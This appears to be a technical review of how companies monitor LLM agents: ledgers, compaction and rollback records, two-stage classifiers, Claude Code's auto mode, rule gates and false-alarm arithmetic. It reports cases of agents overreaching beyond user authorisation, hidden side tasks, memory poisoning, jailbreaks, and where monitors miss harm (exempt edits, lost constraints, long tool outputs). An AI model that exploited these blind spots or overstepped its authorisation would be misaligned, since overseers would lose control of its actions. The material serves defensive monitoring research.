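Hong and colleagues also report that removing the vectors cut accuracy on one benchmark from 93 to 48 per cent. That drop exaggerates the vectors' value, because nearly all the training goes into the compressor and the reader is almost untrained without it. An ordinary fine-tuned model scored 92 per cent on the same benchmark. People also can't read the vectors, so a reviewer who wants to know why TRACE flagged a session has to go back to the log.

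### A ledger that many checks can share

Nagarajan and colleagues tested ledgers as a way to check stored sessions against rules that a company writes later. After an incident, for example, a company may want to know whether any of last month's agents emailed an address that the user never mentioned. Usually, a model rereads every session for each new rule.

In Nagarajan and colleagues' method, a *writer* model reads each trajectory once, without access to the rules, and writes a factual ledger with no verdict. A *reader* model later receives one rule and the ledger, but not the trajectory, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Both are Gemma 4 models with 12 billion parameters. The researchers compared the reader with the same model and a 31-billion-parameter version, both given the full trajectory.

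The study used 900 trajectories, 300 from each of three sources. Those from SHADE-Arena had a median length of about 28,000 tokens, and half contained a hidden side task. The other two sources, τ-bench and τ²-bench, contain customer-service sessions of about 3,700 tokens. Some of the rules forbid a single action, such as deleting a file, and others restate such a rule without naming the tool. A third group of rules depends on several facts, such as whether payments add up to more than $100. Scripts worked out the correct answers from the tool logs.

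The ledger takes two forms. The *structured* ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions with their results, a count of operations and the user's explicit limits. The *narrative* ledger is a detailed chronological account with a target length of about 1,100 tokens.

If writing the ledger costs *W* tokens, one check of the ledger costs *L* and one check of the full trajectory costs *R*, then *k* checks cost *W* + *kL* with a ledger and *kR* without one. The ledger is cheaper when

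*k* > *W* / (*R* − *L*).

On SHADE-Arena, *R* is about 30,100 tokens, *L* about 2,100 and *W* about 31,900. A single check therefore uses more tokens with a ledger (34,000) than without one (30,100), but the ledger saves tokens from the second check onward. Eight checks use 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without. The savings are smaller for the shorter sessions, and on τ²-bench the ledger starts saving tokens only at the third check.

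These figures assume separate checks without caching. If the company runs all eight checks in quick succession, puts the trajectory before the rule in each prompt, and pays a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, rereading costs as much as 50,000 to 60,000 tokens at the normal price, hardly more than the ledger. Putting several rules into one prompt has a similar effect. When Nagarajan and colleagues checked ten rules in a single call, rereading was about as accurate as the ledger and cost about the same. The ledger saves much more when rules arrive weeks apart, because the provider has deleted the cache by then.

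Nagarajan and colleagues, like Pramod and colleagues, measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. Every violating session is paired with every innocent one. A pair counts as 1 if the violating session has the higher suspicion score, 0.5 if the scores are tied and 0 otherwise, and the AUC is the average over all pairs. If two violating sessions score 8 and 4 and three innocent ones score 2, 4 and 6, the six pairs add up to 4.5 and the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The figures below are averages over the rules in each set.

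| Rules | Narrative ledger, 12B reader | Full text, 12B | Full text, 31B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SHADE-Arena, single actions | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, several facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, several facts | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| τ²-bench, reworded rules | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 |

With the same 12B reader, the narrative ledger did significantly better than the full text on four of eight sets of rules, and the two did not differ significantly on the other four. The larger model did better with the full text on some sets, including the τ-bench rules that require counting orders or adding up amounts.

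Monitors with a modest difference in AUC can differ widely in the share of violations they catch at a low false-positive rate. On the SHADE-Arena rules that combine facts, with a false-positive rate of at most 10 per cent, the ledger reader caught 60 per cent of violations. The 31B model reading the full text caught 45 per cent, and the 12B model 6 per cent.

Most of the ledger's lead on those four rules comes from one, the ban on emailing people the user did not mention. The lead may also come more from listing the relevant actions than from the ledger itself. When the 12B model first listed those actions from the full text, the difference between using the ledger and using the full text was no longer significant. But this method requires the model to read about 30,000 tokens and make a new list for every rule.

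The form of the record also mattered. When an action had a recipient, an amount or a file, the narrative ledger recorded that detail alongside the action 71 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the structured ledger. One structured ledger collapsed ten purchases into a single line and lost an amount that a spending rule depended on. A brief summary did poorly even on rules about single actions, with an AUC of 0.743. Attaching the full action log to the narrative ledger added text but reduced its AUC to 0.691 on the SHADE-Arena rules that combine facts.

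If the logs include the details of each tool call, an ordinary script may be enough to check simple rules. On the single-action rules in τ-bench, a script that extracted addresses, amounts and file names scored 0.963, compared with 0.938 for the ledger, but the script could read some details that the ledger's writer did not receive. On rules that combine facts, the script scored 0.496, no better than chance.

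Ledgers failed when the evidence was in long tool outputs or in the wording of messages. On 159 sessions in which agents operated a computer, the narrative ledger's AUC was 0.770, against 0.896 for the full text, because the writer had left out evidence from files and command outputs. A structured ledger's AUC rose to 0.855 when the actions that changed something were attached, but the reader had to process 14,900 tokens instead of 1,500. On two rules that require judging content, such as whether an email reveals someone's private information, the narrative ledger scored 0.127 lower than the full text. Some ledgers also failed to record whether the user or the agent had taken an action, so the reader counted the user's actions against the agent.

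Nagarajan and colleagues advise companies to keep the original trajectories, because if the ledger omits a fact, every later check will lack it too. They did not test agents that try to keep facts out of the ledger.

A blocking check would need a ledger that grows during the session, which they did not test either. If that ledger were about 4 per cent as long as the original, like the narrative ledger, the monitor would read about 2,400 tokens of history at step 120 instead of 60,000. But the writer would have to choose what to record as it went along, which is the problem that Hong and colleagues saw in MAGE.

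### When the agent's own history changes

The *harness*, the software that runs the agent between model calls, also condenses the agent's own history into summaries, a process called *compaction*. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that in one test suite, compaction kept only 17 per cent of the user's constraints on average. Extracting these constraints separately and pinning them in the context preserved most of them.

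A monitor that reads the agent's current context instead of the original log lacks the same information, so it could miss a violation like the pull request in OpenAI's speedrun episode.

Harnesses can also shorten the context by replacing old tool outputs with placeholders, which leaves the user's words unchanged. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as agents with summaries, at lower cost. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that constraints disappear because summarizing rewrites them, not because the context gets shorter. That is plausible, but the number of solved tasks is weak evidence about whether an agent still follows its instructions.

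In a *rollback*, the harness returns the agent to an earlier point after a failed attempt. This removes the failed turns from the agent's history, but it can't unsend an email that the agent sent during them. A monitor that reads only the restored history would miss that email.

The removed turns can also still influence the model, because some servers keep the cached keys and values from an abandoned attempt. In a study of seven families of open-weight models, these leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state across the interruption, and less with prefix caches that require an exact match. Where it occurs, no text record explains the agent's decision.

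Under one proposal, the harness writes a small record whenever information moves between the agent's context, its stored history, its long-term memory and the outside world. For a compaction, the record lists which constraints and identifiers survived. For a rollback, it links the restored files and history to the server's cache. Each record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes are detectable. The harness stores the records where the agent can't edit them.

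Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 trajectories, after inserting faults into half of them. Using only a log of tool calls, they detected 17 per cent of the faults. Using their own records, they detected 92 per cent with fixed rules and 98 per cent when a model also checked for lost constraints, with no false alarms in either case. The records were designed to capture these kinds of faults, so detection rates would probably be lower in real use.

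The fixed checks took a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond each, and the records averaged about 500 bytes. Checking whether a paraphrased constraint has survived takes an extra model call, and malicious text in the history could mislead the model that does the checking. Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting the user's constraints before the agent reads anything from outside, so that such text can't alter them.

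## Cheap filters in front of expensive checks

A shorter record makes each check cheaper, while a filter reduces the number of expensive checks.

### The arithmetic of two stages

If the filter costs *c*₁ per step, the expensive check costs *c*₂, and the filter passes on a share *f* of all steps, the mean cost per step is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

The invented company could use Claude Haiku 5.5 as the filter and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the expensive check. With working caches, checking every step of every session costs about $1,100 a day on Haiku and $12,500 on Sonnet. If the Haiku filter sends one step in ten to Sonnet, the formula gives $1,100 plus a tenth of $12,500, or $2,350 a day. This assumes that each Sonnet check costs the same even when the company runs fewer of them, which is often untrue with caching.

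Since nearly all steps are harmless, *f* nearly equals the filter's false-positive rate per step. A rate of 10 per cent would be unworkable in a monitor that stopped the agent or called a reviewer at every flag, but in a filter a false positive only triggers one more check.

A filter's misses matter more than its false alarms, since the expensive check can't correct them. Suppose the filter alone would catch 95 per cent of harmful steps and the expensive check alone 90 per cent. If the expensive check would also miss every harmful step the filter misses, the pair still catches 90 per cent. If the two miss entirely different steps, the pair catches 85 per cent.

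The company can lower the filter's threshold to miss fewer harmful sessions, but it then has to pay for more checks. Suppose that passing on 20 per cent of steps instead of 10 raises the share of harmful sessions that reach the Sonnet check from 90 to 95 per cent. With ten harmful sessions a day, the company would pay another $1,250 a day for an average of half a session more to reach the check, or $2,500 for each additional harmful session.

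To find out what the filter misses, the company also has to run the expensive check on some of the steps that the filter clears. OpenAI does this with a random 5 per cent of them. If the filter sends 10 per cent of steps to the expensive check, sampling 5 per cent of the rest increases the number of expensive checks by 45 per cent.

### Constitutional classifiers

Some of the clearest measurements of added compute and false alarms come from chat. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained models to block conversations that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their first prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the guarded model by 23.7 per cent.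 In this version, one classifier read every prompt and another read every answer, with no filter in front of them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced this pair with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50 per cent more compute. They then put a filter in front of the main classifier. The filter was about a third as large and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. The formula gives mean compute of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the main classifier. The filter uses 77 per cent of this, the same share the paper reports.

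Once the filter accounts for most of the compute, reducing the compute it uses saves more than passing on fewer cases. The final system therefore uses a linear probe, which reads numbers that the guarded model has already computed. On one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5 per cent of traffic passed on, the formula gives 0.055 times the compute of the main classifier. This is about an eighth of the previous 0.43, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

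| System | Relative compute | Refusals in production | Serious jailbreaks found by testers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model as filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe as filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

These results show no sign that filtering let more attacks through, though the counts are too small to rule out a modest loss. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows. A newer main classifier and a more efficient software pipeline account for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the filter.

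Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1 per cent for the final system, measured against Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, and a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, down from the earlier 0.38 per cent. Filtering can't account for most of that drop, because the unfiltered pair in the paper's table already refused only 0.073 per cent.

An agent monitor may save less. Cunningham and colleagues analysed their probe on exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, a fifth of a finished session at the invented company. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, probes often failed on much longer texts. A company that rents its agent's model through an API usually can't read the activations a probe needs, so it has to pay for a filter of its own.

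### Claude Code's classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, the list of exemptions is a filter that uses no tokens. It covers file reads, searches and edits inside the project, as well as actions that match a user's narrow rules, such as permission to run one test command. Auto mode suspends broader rules. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script. A filter that used these rules would clear the commands most able to do damage.

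Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, describes exceptions that add or remove classifier checks. The classifier checks an edit to a protected file even if a user's rule allows it. If the agent writes a program that makes many tool calls, an option called Code Mode has the classifier check the program once instead of checking each call inside it.

The remaining actions go to the first stage, which gives a single-token answer and errs towards blocking. The second stage rechecks only the flagged actions, this time with reasoning. This saves the cost of reasoning on most actions but not the cost of reading. On the invented company's sessions, Sonnet 5.5 would cost $1.85 if it read the full history and reasoned for 300 tokens at every step, and $1.38 if it reasoned only about the 8.5 per cent of steps that the first stage flagged. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per check, these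 costs would be $3.25 and $1.50.

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. (By November 2026, the default was Sonnet 5.) All rates are per action.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Real traffic inside Anthropic | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
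| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Assuming nearly all of the 10,000 real actions were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them, and the second stage cleared 810 of those and blocked 40. The first stage missed 18 of the 1,000 attempts at data theft, and the second stage cleared 39 of the remaining 982.

*Overreach* means the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by using a password it found. The overall miss rate of 17 per cent on 52 such actions is nine misses. The first stage's rate of 6.6 per cent would be 3.4 actions. Anthropic doesn't explain the fraction, but the first stage presumably missed three or four. The second stage then wrongly cleared five or six of the 48 or 49 it received.

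The second stage cleared about 95 per cent of the harmless actions it received and about 11 per cent of the overreach. The value of this trade-off depends on how common overreach is. If overreach made up one action in 10,000, the second stage would prevent nearly 8,000 wrong blocks for every extra harmful action it let through. The 0.4 per cent of harmless actions that are still blocked add up over a long session, although the agent can usually retry after a wrong block without losing the whole task.

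The miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. With nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

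Newer results look better but are hard to compare with these. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent) of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted for a study. Real overreach is often less obvious because it looks like sensible problem-solving. In a separate test, the safety research company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The lower figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen and worked on, but the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Apollo had kept back. Anthropic published no new false-positive rate with either result, so the classifier may have become more accurate or may simply block more actions overall.

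Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far more misses when they gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous instructions. Their 128 scenarios covered jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services, and differed in how specific the instruction was and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond the user's instructions. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81 per cent.

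The exemptions account for much of this. Ninety-three of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, and the published rates imply that 51 of these were harmful, which even a perfect classifier would have missed. The classifier checked the other 160 actions, missing 70 per cent of the harmful ones and blocking 32 per cent of the harmless ones. A Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification, and the scenarios concentrate on borderline cases, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

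The two stages of auto mode also lack the same information, because they read the same text. For example, neither can enforce an instruction that compaction has removed.

Sometimes a command's text doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge it, however carefully a model reasons about it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks that auto mode allowed because the command was exactly what the user had asked for. In one, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also dropped three tables. The paper's method tries the command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of what changed, typically 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 for the raw trace. With the report, the model blocked both commands. The reports raised the API cost only from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

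### A filter made of rules

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a filter, called a *gate*, that uses no model. Some of its rules, called single-event rules here, test only the action the agent is about to take, for example whether it is a shell command or contains a certain text pattern. Sequence rules also require a match earlier in the session. At the invented company, a single-event rule could select every upload to an outside server for further checking. With a sequence rule, the gate could select only uploads that follow access to customer data. The agent copied the customer list at step 90, so the gate would then select the upload at step 120, provided that the copying matched the rule's pattern for access.

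When a rule fires, Claude Sonnet 5.5 audits the action before it runs. The model receives the task description, the most recent records of the session and a description of the rule, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the rules. It started with one rule, which passed on every action that could change something or send information out, and a generic prompt for the auditor. In each of five rounds, it studied the missed attacks, the false alarms and how often each rule had fired, and then proposed new rules and a new prompt. The proposal replaced the old version only if it increased

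*J* = TPR − FPR − *λC*/*C*₀.

TPR and FPR are the detection rate and the false-positive rate per run, *C* is the average number of audit tokens per run, and *C*₀ is the same average for the starting version. With *λ* set to 0.1, cutting audit tokens to zero would raise *J* as much as a gain of ten percentage points in detection. On the 80 runs used for tuning, *J* began at 0.475 − 0.050 − 0.100 = 0.325. After five rounds, detection had doubled to 95 per cent, false positives had risen to 7.5 per cent and token use had fallen by 54 per cent, raising *J* to 0.829. Lower token use accounted for only about a tenth of the increase in *J*.

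This objective gives equal weight to a percentage point of false positives and a percentage point of missed attacks. At the invented company, a point of false positives would mean 100 false alarms a day, while a point of missed attacks would mean one missed session every ten days. A company with so few harmful sessions would have to penalise false positives much more heavily.

For the final test, Zhang and colleagues replayed 149 recorded runs, 81 of them unsafe, from OpenAgentSafety, a collection of simulated office tasks. The agents were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

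| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate and prompt | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used 69 per cent fewer tokens than the full audit. It caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66 and raised 4 false alarms instead of 8. The tuning changed both the auditor's prompt and the rules, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

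The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned version missed, and missed three that the tuned version caught. In five of the ten, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor checked the relevant actions but rated them too mildly or returned too few suspicious verdicts.

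The false-positive rate is less certain than it looks in the table. In a validation set with only 33 safe runs, the tuned version flagged 24.2 per cent of them, up from 12.1 per cent before tuning. Many of the tasks in that set had also appeared in the tuning data, which should have made the set easier. Across the validation and test sets, the tuned version raised 12 false alarms in 101 safe runs, about twice the rate in the final test alone.

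Some detections also had little to do with the auditor's judgement. Anthropic's safety system sometimes refused to process an audit request because the session contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Refusals alone account for 14 of the tuned version's 59 detections. In one case, the provider refused a request because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted it when the researchers removed that word. Blocking an action that the auditor can't assess is a reasonable precaution, but the company then depends on a safety system that the provider controls and can change.

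Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results under other rules for flagging a run:

| Flagging rule | Full audit: detected | Full audit: false positives | Tuned gate: detected | Tuned gate: false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As reported | 81.5% | 11.8% | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| Refusals ignored | at least 64.2% | at least 8.8% | at least 55.6% | at least 4.4% |
| One malicious verdict or refusal required | 61.7% | 7.4% | 63.0% | 4.4% |

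The figures without refusals are lower bounds because the audit stopped at a refusal, and a later action might have led to a flag. The full audit lost its lead when three suspicious verdicts no longer counted as a detection, so much of that lead came from having more chances to collect suspicious verdicts. Runs through the gate averaged 2.33 audits, so a typical run could not collect three suspicious verdicts.

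Zhang and colleagues also simulated two systems of several cooperating agents, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. The gated audit caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms. It used 82 per cent fewer tokens than the full audit in one system and 86 per cent fewer in the other. Most of the savings came from harmless runs in which the gate almost never fired. Real agents often have legitimate reasons to delete data or use passwords, and the researchers list such cases as future work.

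### Whether skipped checks lose the cache

The runs in the main test had only about eight actions each, so rereading cost little. In a 200-step session, the price of an occasional check depends heavily on whether the provider still has the earlier text in its cache. Zhang and colleagues' token counts give a first look at this:

| Method | Fresh input per run | Cached input per run | Output per run | Cached share of input |
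|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Audit of every action | 24,800 | 21,100 | 1,870 | 46% |
| Untuned gate | 26,300 | 6,400 | 1,210 | 20% |
| Tuned gate and prompt | 7,700 | 6,100 | 720 | 44% |

The untuned gate skipped fewer than a fifth of the audits, yet the auditor read more uncached input than when it checked everything. The gate used 29 per cent fewer tokens but cut the bill by only about 7 per cent at Sonnet 5.5's prices, excluding any fee for writing to the cache. This would be expected if skipping checks means losing cached input. But the tuned gate skipped far more audits, had nearly the same cached share as the full audit, and cut the bill by about 67 per cent.

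The paper does not settle the question. It gives no cache lifetime. The auditor received only the most recent records, so older records dropping out of the prompt could also have broken the cache. The tuning rewrote the prompt, which may have changed how much fixed text the provider could reuse. A replay can also run through recorded actions much faster than a live agent takes them, which leaves less time for the cache to expire.

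For the invented company, whether the filter saves money could depend on whether Sonnet's cache survives between checks. Suppose the Haiku filter sends every tenth step to Sonnet, which then reads the full history. If the cache survives, Sonnet's checks cost $0.35 a session, more than the $0.125 the simple formula gives, because Sonnet still has to process all the new text once. The daily bill, including the filter, is then about $4,600 instead of $2,350. If the cache expires before every check, Sonnet's checks cost $2.10 a session and the daily bill rises to about $22,100. Checking every step with Sonnet from a working cache would cost $12,500 a day.

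Auto mode avoids this problem because its first stage runs on the same model and keeps using the cache, but the operator pays that model's rate to read the history for every check. Another way is to give the expensive check a short record. If Sonnet reads only the last 20 steps, a check costs about two cents even without a cache, or $0.40 a session for 20 checks, but Sonnet can't consider anything earlier.

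## How false alarms add up over a session

The check that makes the final decision needs a far lower false-positive rate than the filter does. Even a per-step rate that looks negligible can add up to a high rate per session.

### From one check to 200

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability *a*, so it leaves the step alone with probability 1 − *a*. If the checks are independent, it leaves all *n* steps of a harmless session alone with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

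1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

Claude Code's two-stage classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a harmless session with 200 checks has a 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, chance of at least one false alarm. The invented company would have about 5,500 harmless sessions a day with at least one false alarm, and about 8,000 false alarms in total.

To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of sessions, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026 per cent per check, a sixteenth of the classifier's rate. The table shows how quickly the chance of a false alarm grows.

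| Checks in the session | 0.4% per check | 0.1% per check | 0.026% per check |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 18% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 55% | 18% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 63% | 23% |

Small errors in measuring *a* also grow over a session. Anthropic's 0.4 per cent is based on only about 40 wrong blocks, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.29 to 0.54 per cent. Over 200 checks, that range becomes a 44 to 66 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A rate as low as 0.026 per cent is hard to verify, because the company would need about 11,700 harmless test steps without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that it had reached it.

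Extra checks give the monitor more chances to catch real harm only when they fall on harmful steps, and a longer session doesn't necessarily contain more of those. In *StepShield*, the language-model judge's score for timely detection fell from 0.71 on trajectories of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on those of 15 to 20.

### When one false alarm predicts the next

The checks in a session are rarely independent. They concern the same user, task and agent, and a stateful monitor rereads much of the same text each time. If it flags a harmless upload at step 40, it may well flag a similar one at step 60.

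*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) bounds the chance of at least one false alarm without assuming independence. The chance lies between *a*, when all the alarms fall in the same sessions, and *na* (or 1, if *na* is larger), when no session has more than one. For 200 checks at 0.4 per cent, the range is 0.4 to 80 per cent. If the company divides its 5 per cent target by 200 and holds each check to 0.025 per cent, the upper limit guarantees that at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions will have a false alarm, however the alarms are related.

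Clustering false alarms changes the number of sessions affected but not the average number of false alarms, which remains *na*, or 0.8 per session. Suppose one session in ten comes from a team that regularly uploads files to a partner's server, and the monitor wrongly flags 3.1 per cent of the steps in those sessions and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. The overall false alarm rate is still 0.4 per cent.

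| Pattern of false alarms | Harmless sessions affected | False alarms per affected session |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent, same rate everywhere | 55% | 1.5 |
| One session in ten at 3.1%, the rest at 0.1% | 26% | 3.0 |
| All in the same sessions | 0.4% | 200 |

Every row has about 8,000 false alarms a day. In the second row, the team's sessions average six false alarms each, which could make the monitor nearly unusable for that team while most other users never notice it. But the company may be able to remove most of the alarms with one narrow exemption for uploads to that server.

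In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) compared the formula with real flags. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and another pressed it to reveal the secret over up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations before each of its outputs. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5 per cent of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret.

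Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls. The formula predicts that 69 per cent of them would have at least one flag, and 59 per cent did. Raghav attributes the difference to clustering, which is plausible, but his counts imply only 51 such episodes, so the difference is about five episodes. Chance or differences in episode length could also explain it. In this experiment, at least, assuming independence gave a reasonable first estimate.

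An agent's habits can have a much larger effect on the false-alarm rate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector meant to find sessions in which an attacker had planted false information in an agent's memory. The detector flagged 41.2 per cent of 4,160 harmless sessions run with 13 models. The rate depended mainly on how each model behaved, although the researchers had expected it to rise as the agents stored more facts. In 200 further sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 never looked up a stored fact before sending a message, and the published rates imply that the detector flagged none of them. A company that switches its agent to another model could therefore see its false-alarm rate change even if the monitor and the users' tasks stay the same.

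Clustering also matters when repeated alarms have a larger consequence than single ones. In Anthropic's auto mode, an agent can usually just retry after a single denial, but after three in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4 per cent of checks, about one 200-step session in 80,000 would have three in a row. But an agent may respond to the refusal of a legitimate upload by trying the same upload another way. If half of all false denials led to another on the next check, with the overall rate unchanged, about one session in ten would reach three in a row.

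### Fewer checks, and what a 10 per cent denial rate means

The company can also reduce *n* by exempting some steps, such as file reads and searches, from monitoring. If it exempts 150 of the 200 steps in a session, and the remaining 50 each have a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, the chance of a false alarm in the session falls from 55 to 18 per cent.

That is probably too optimistic, because the steps a company can safely exempt often cause few false alarms anyway. Suppose the 150 exempt steps had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and the other 50 had 1.3 per cent, which again averages 0.4 per cent. Exempting the 150 would then reduce the share of affected sessions only from 55 to 48 per cent. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 test actions included exempt ones. If they did, the 0.4 per cent already reflects the benefit of the exemptions, and the company can't count it again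 by lowering *n*.

As a rough comparison from real use, auto mode's classifier denied at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, since mid-May 2026, according to Anthropic. If every denial were a false alarm and the alarms were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per check would produce this result in sessions of about 26 checks. Longer sessions could also produce it if the denials clustered.

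Not every denial is a false alarm. Anthropic describes one of its own sessions in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, which the classifier correctly blocked. The 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions with a denial therefore includes correct denials, and the share with a false one is the same or lower. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but it is weak evidence for either claim unless we know how many denials were correct.

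### Setting the threshold on whole sessions

A company that cares about false alarms per session can set its threshold directly on sessions, without the formula. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this with a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. A safe sequence counts as one false alarm if any of its steps triggers the monitor. The fixed threshold did about as well as more elaborate sequential tests on mathematical reasoning and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers.

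For example, the invented company could collect 999 harmless sessions and record the most suspicious score in each. One of the methods that Schirmer and colleagues use adds one to both the number of flagged sessions and the total. For a 5 per cent target, the company would set the threshold so that no more than 49 sessions exceed it, since (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5 per cent. Each session counts once, so it doesn't matter how strongly its steps are related.

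This method needs many whole sessions, even when a few would supply thousands of steps. Gao shows that a company needs at least 59 independent harmless sessions to be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate is at most 5 per cent. By the same formula, a 1 per cent target requires 299. One of Gao's test sets had only 23 independent groups of harmless cases, too few to set a threshold for even a 10 per cent target.

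The sessions used to set the threshold must also resemble the ones the monitor will later check. On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which outside text is designed to hijack an agent, Gao set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and got 18.7 to 20 per cent on new tasks. Each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so these are not rates for single sessions, but they show that even a carefully chosen threshold can transfer badly. Similarly, if the company set its threshold for a rate of 5 per cent on 200-step sessions and its sessions then doubled in length, the rate would rise to nearly 10 per cent, assuming the checks are independent.

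Raising the threshold enough to limit false alarms over a whole session can also make a monitor miss much more harm. At Raghav's original threshold, the probe caught 82 per cent of the calls that leaked the secret. When Raghav raised the threshold so that the probe flagged anything in only about one in twenty harmless episodes, it caught 21 per cent. Even that trade-off looks somewhat better than it would on new episodes, because he chose the stricter threshold using the test episodes.

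### One verdict for the whole session

A trajectory-level check that gives a single verdict has only one chance to raise a false alarm (*n* = 1), so it can have a much higher error rate than a per-step check and still flag fewer harmless sessions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 24 per cent of safe trajectories. That is a poor result, but it is less than half of the 55 per cent that 200 independent checks would flag with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent each. If the company asked for a new verdict every 20 steps, a 200-step session would have ten chances for a false alarm, though these would probably be closely related because each verdict would cover much of the same text.

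The single verdict has to account for every suspicious-looking action in the session, and long legitimate work may contain many. An agent repairing a security flaw might read system logs, test access permissions and delete temporary files, all of which an intruder would also do. *DriftNet* (2026) reports this kind of confusion in a detector that classifies whole trajectories. Six of the detector's 14 false alarms came from coding tasks, including some in which the agent applied security patches, cleaned up files or inspected logs. Another six came from web tasks, where ordinary browsing also involves visiting unfamiliar sites. The detector raised no false alarms in 209 harmless medical sessions.

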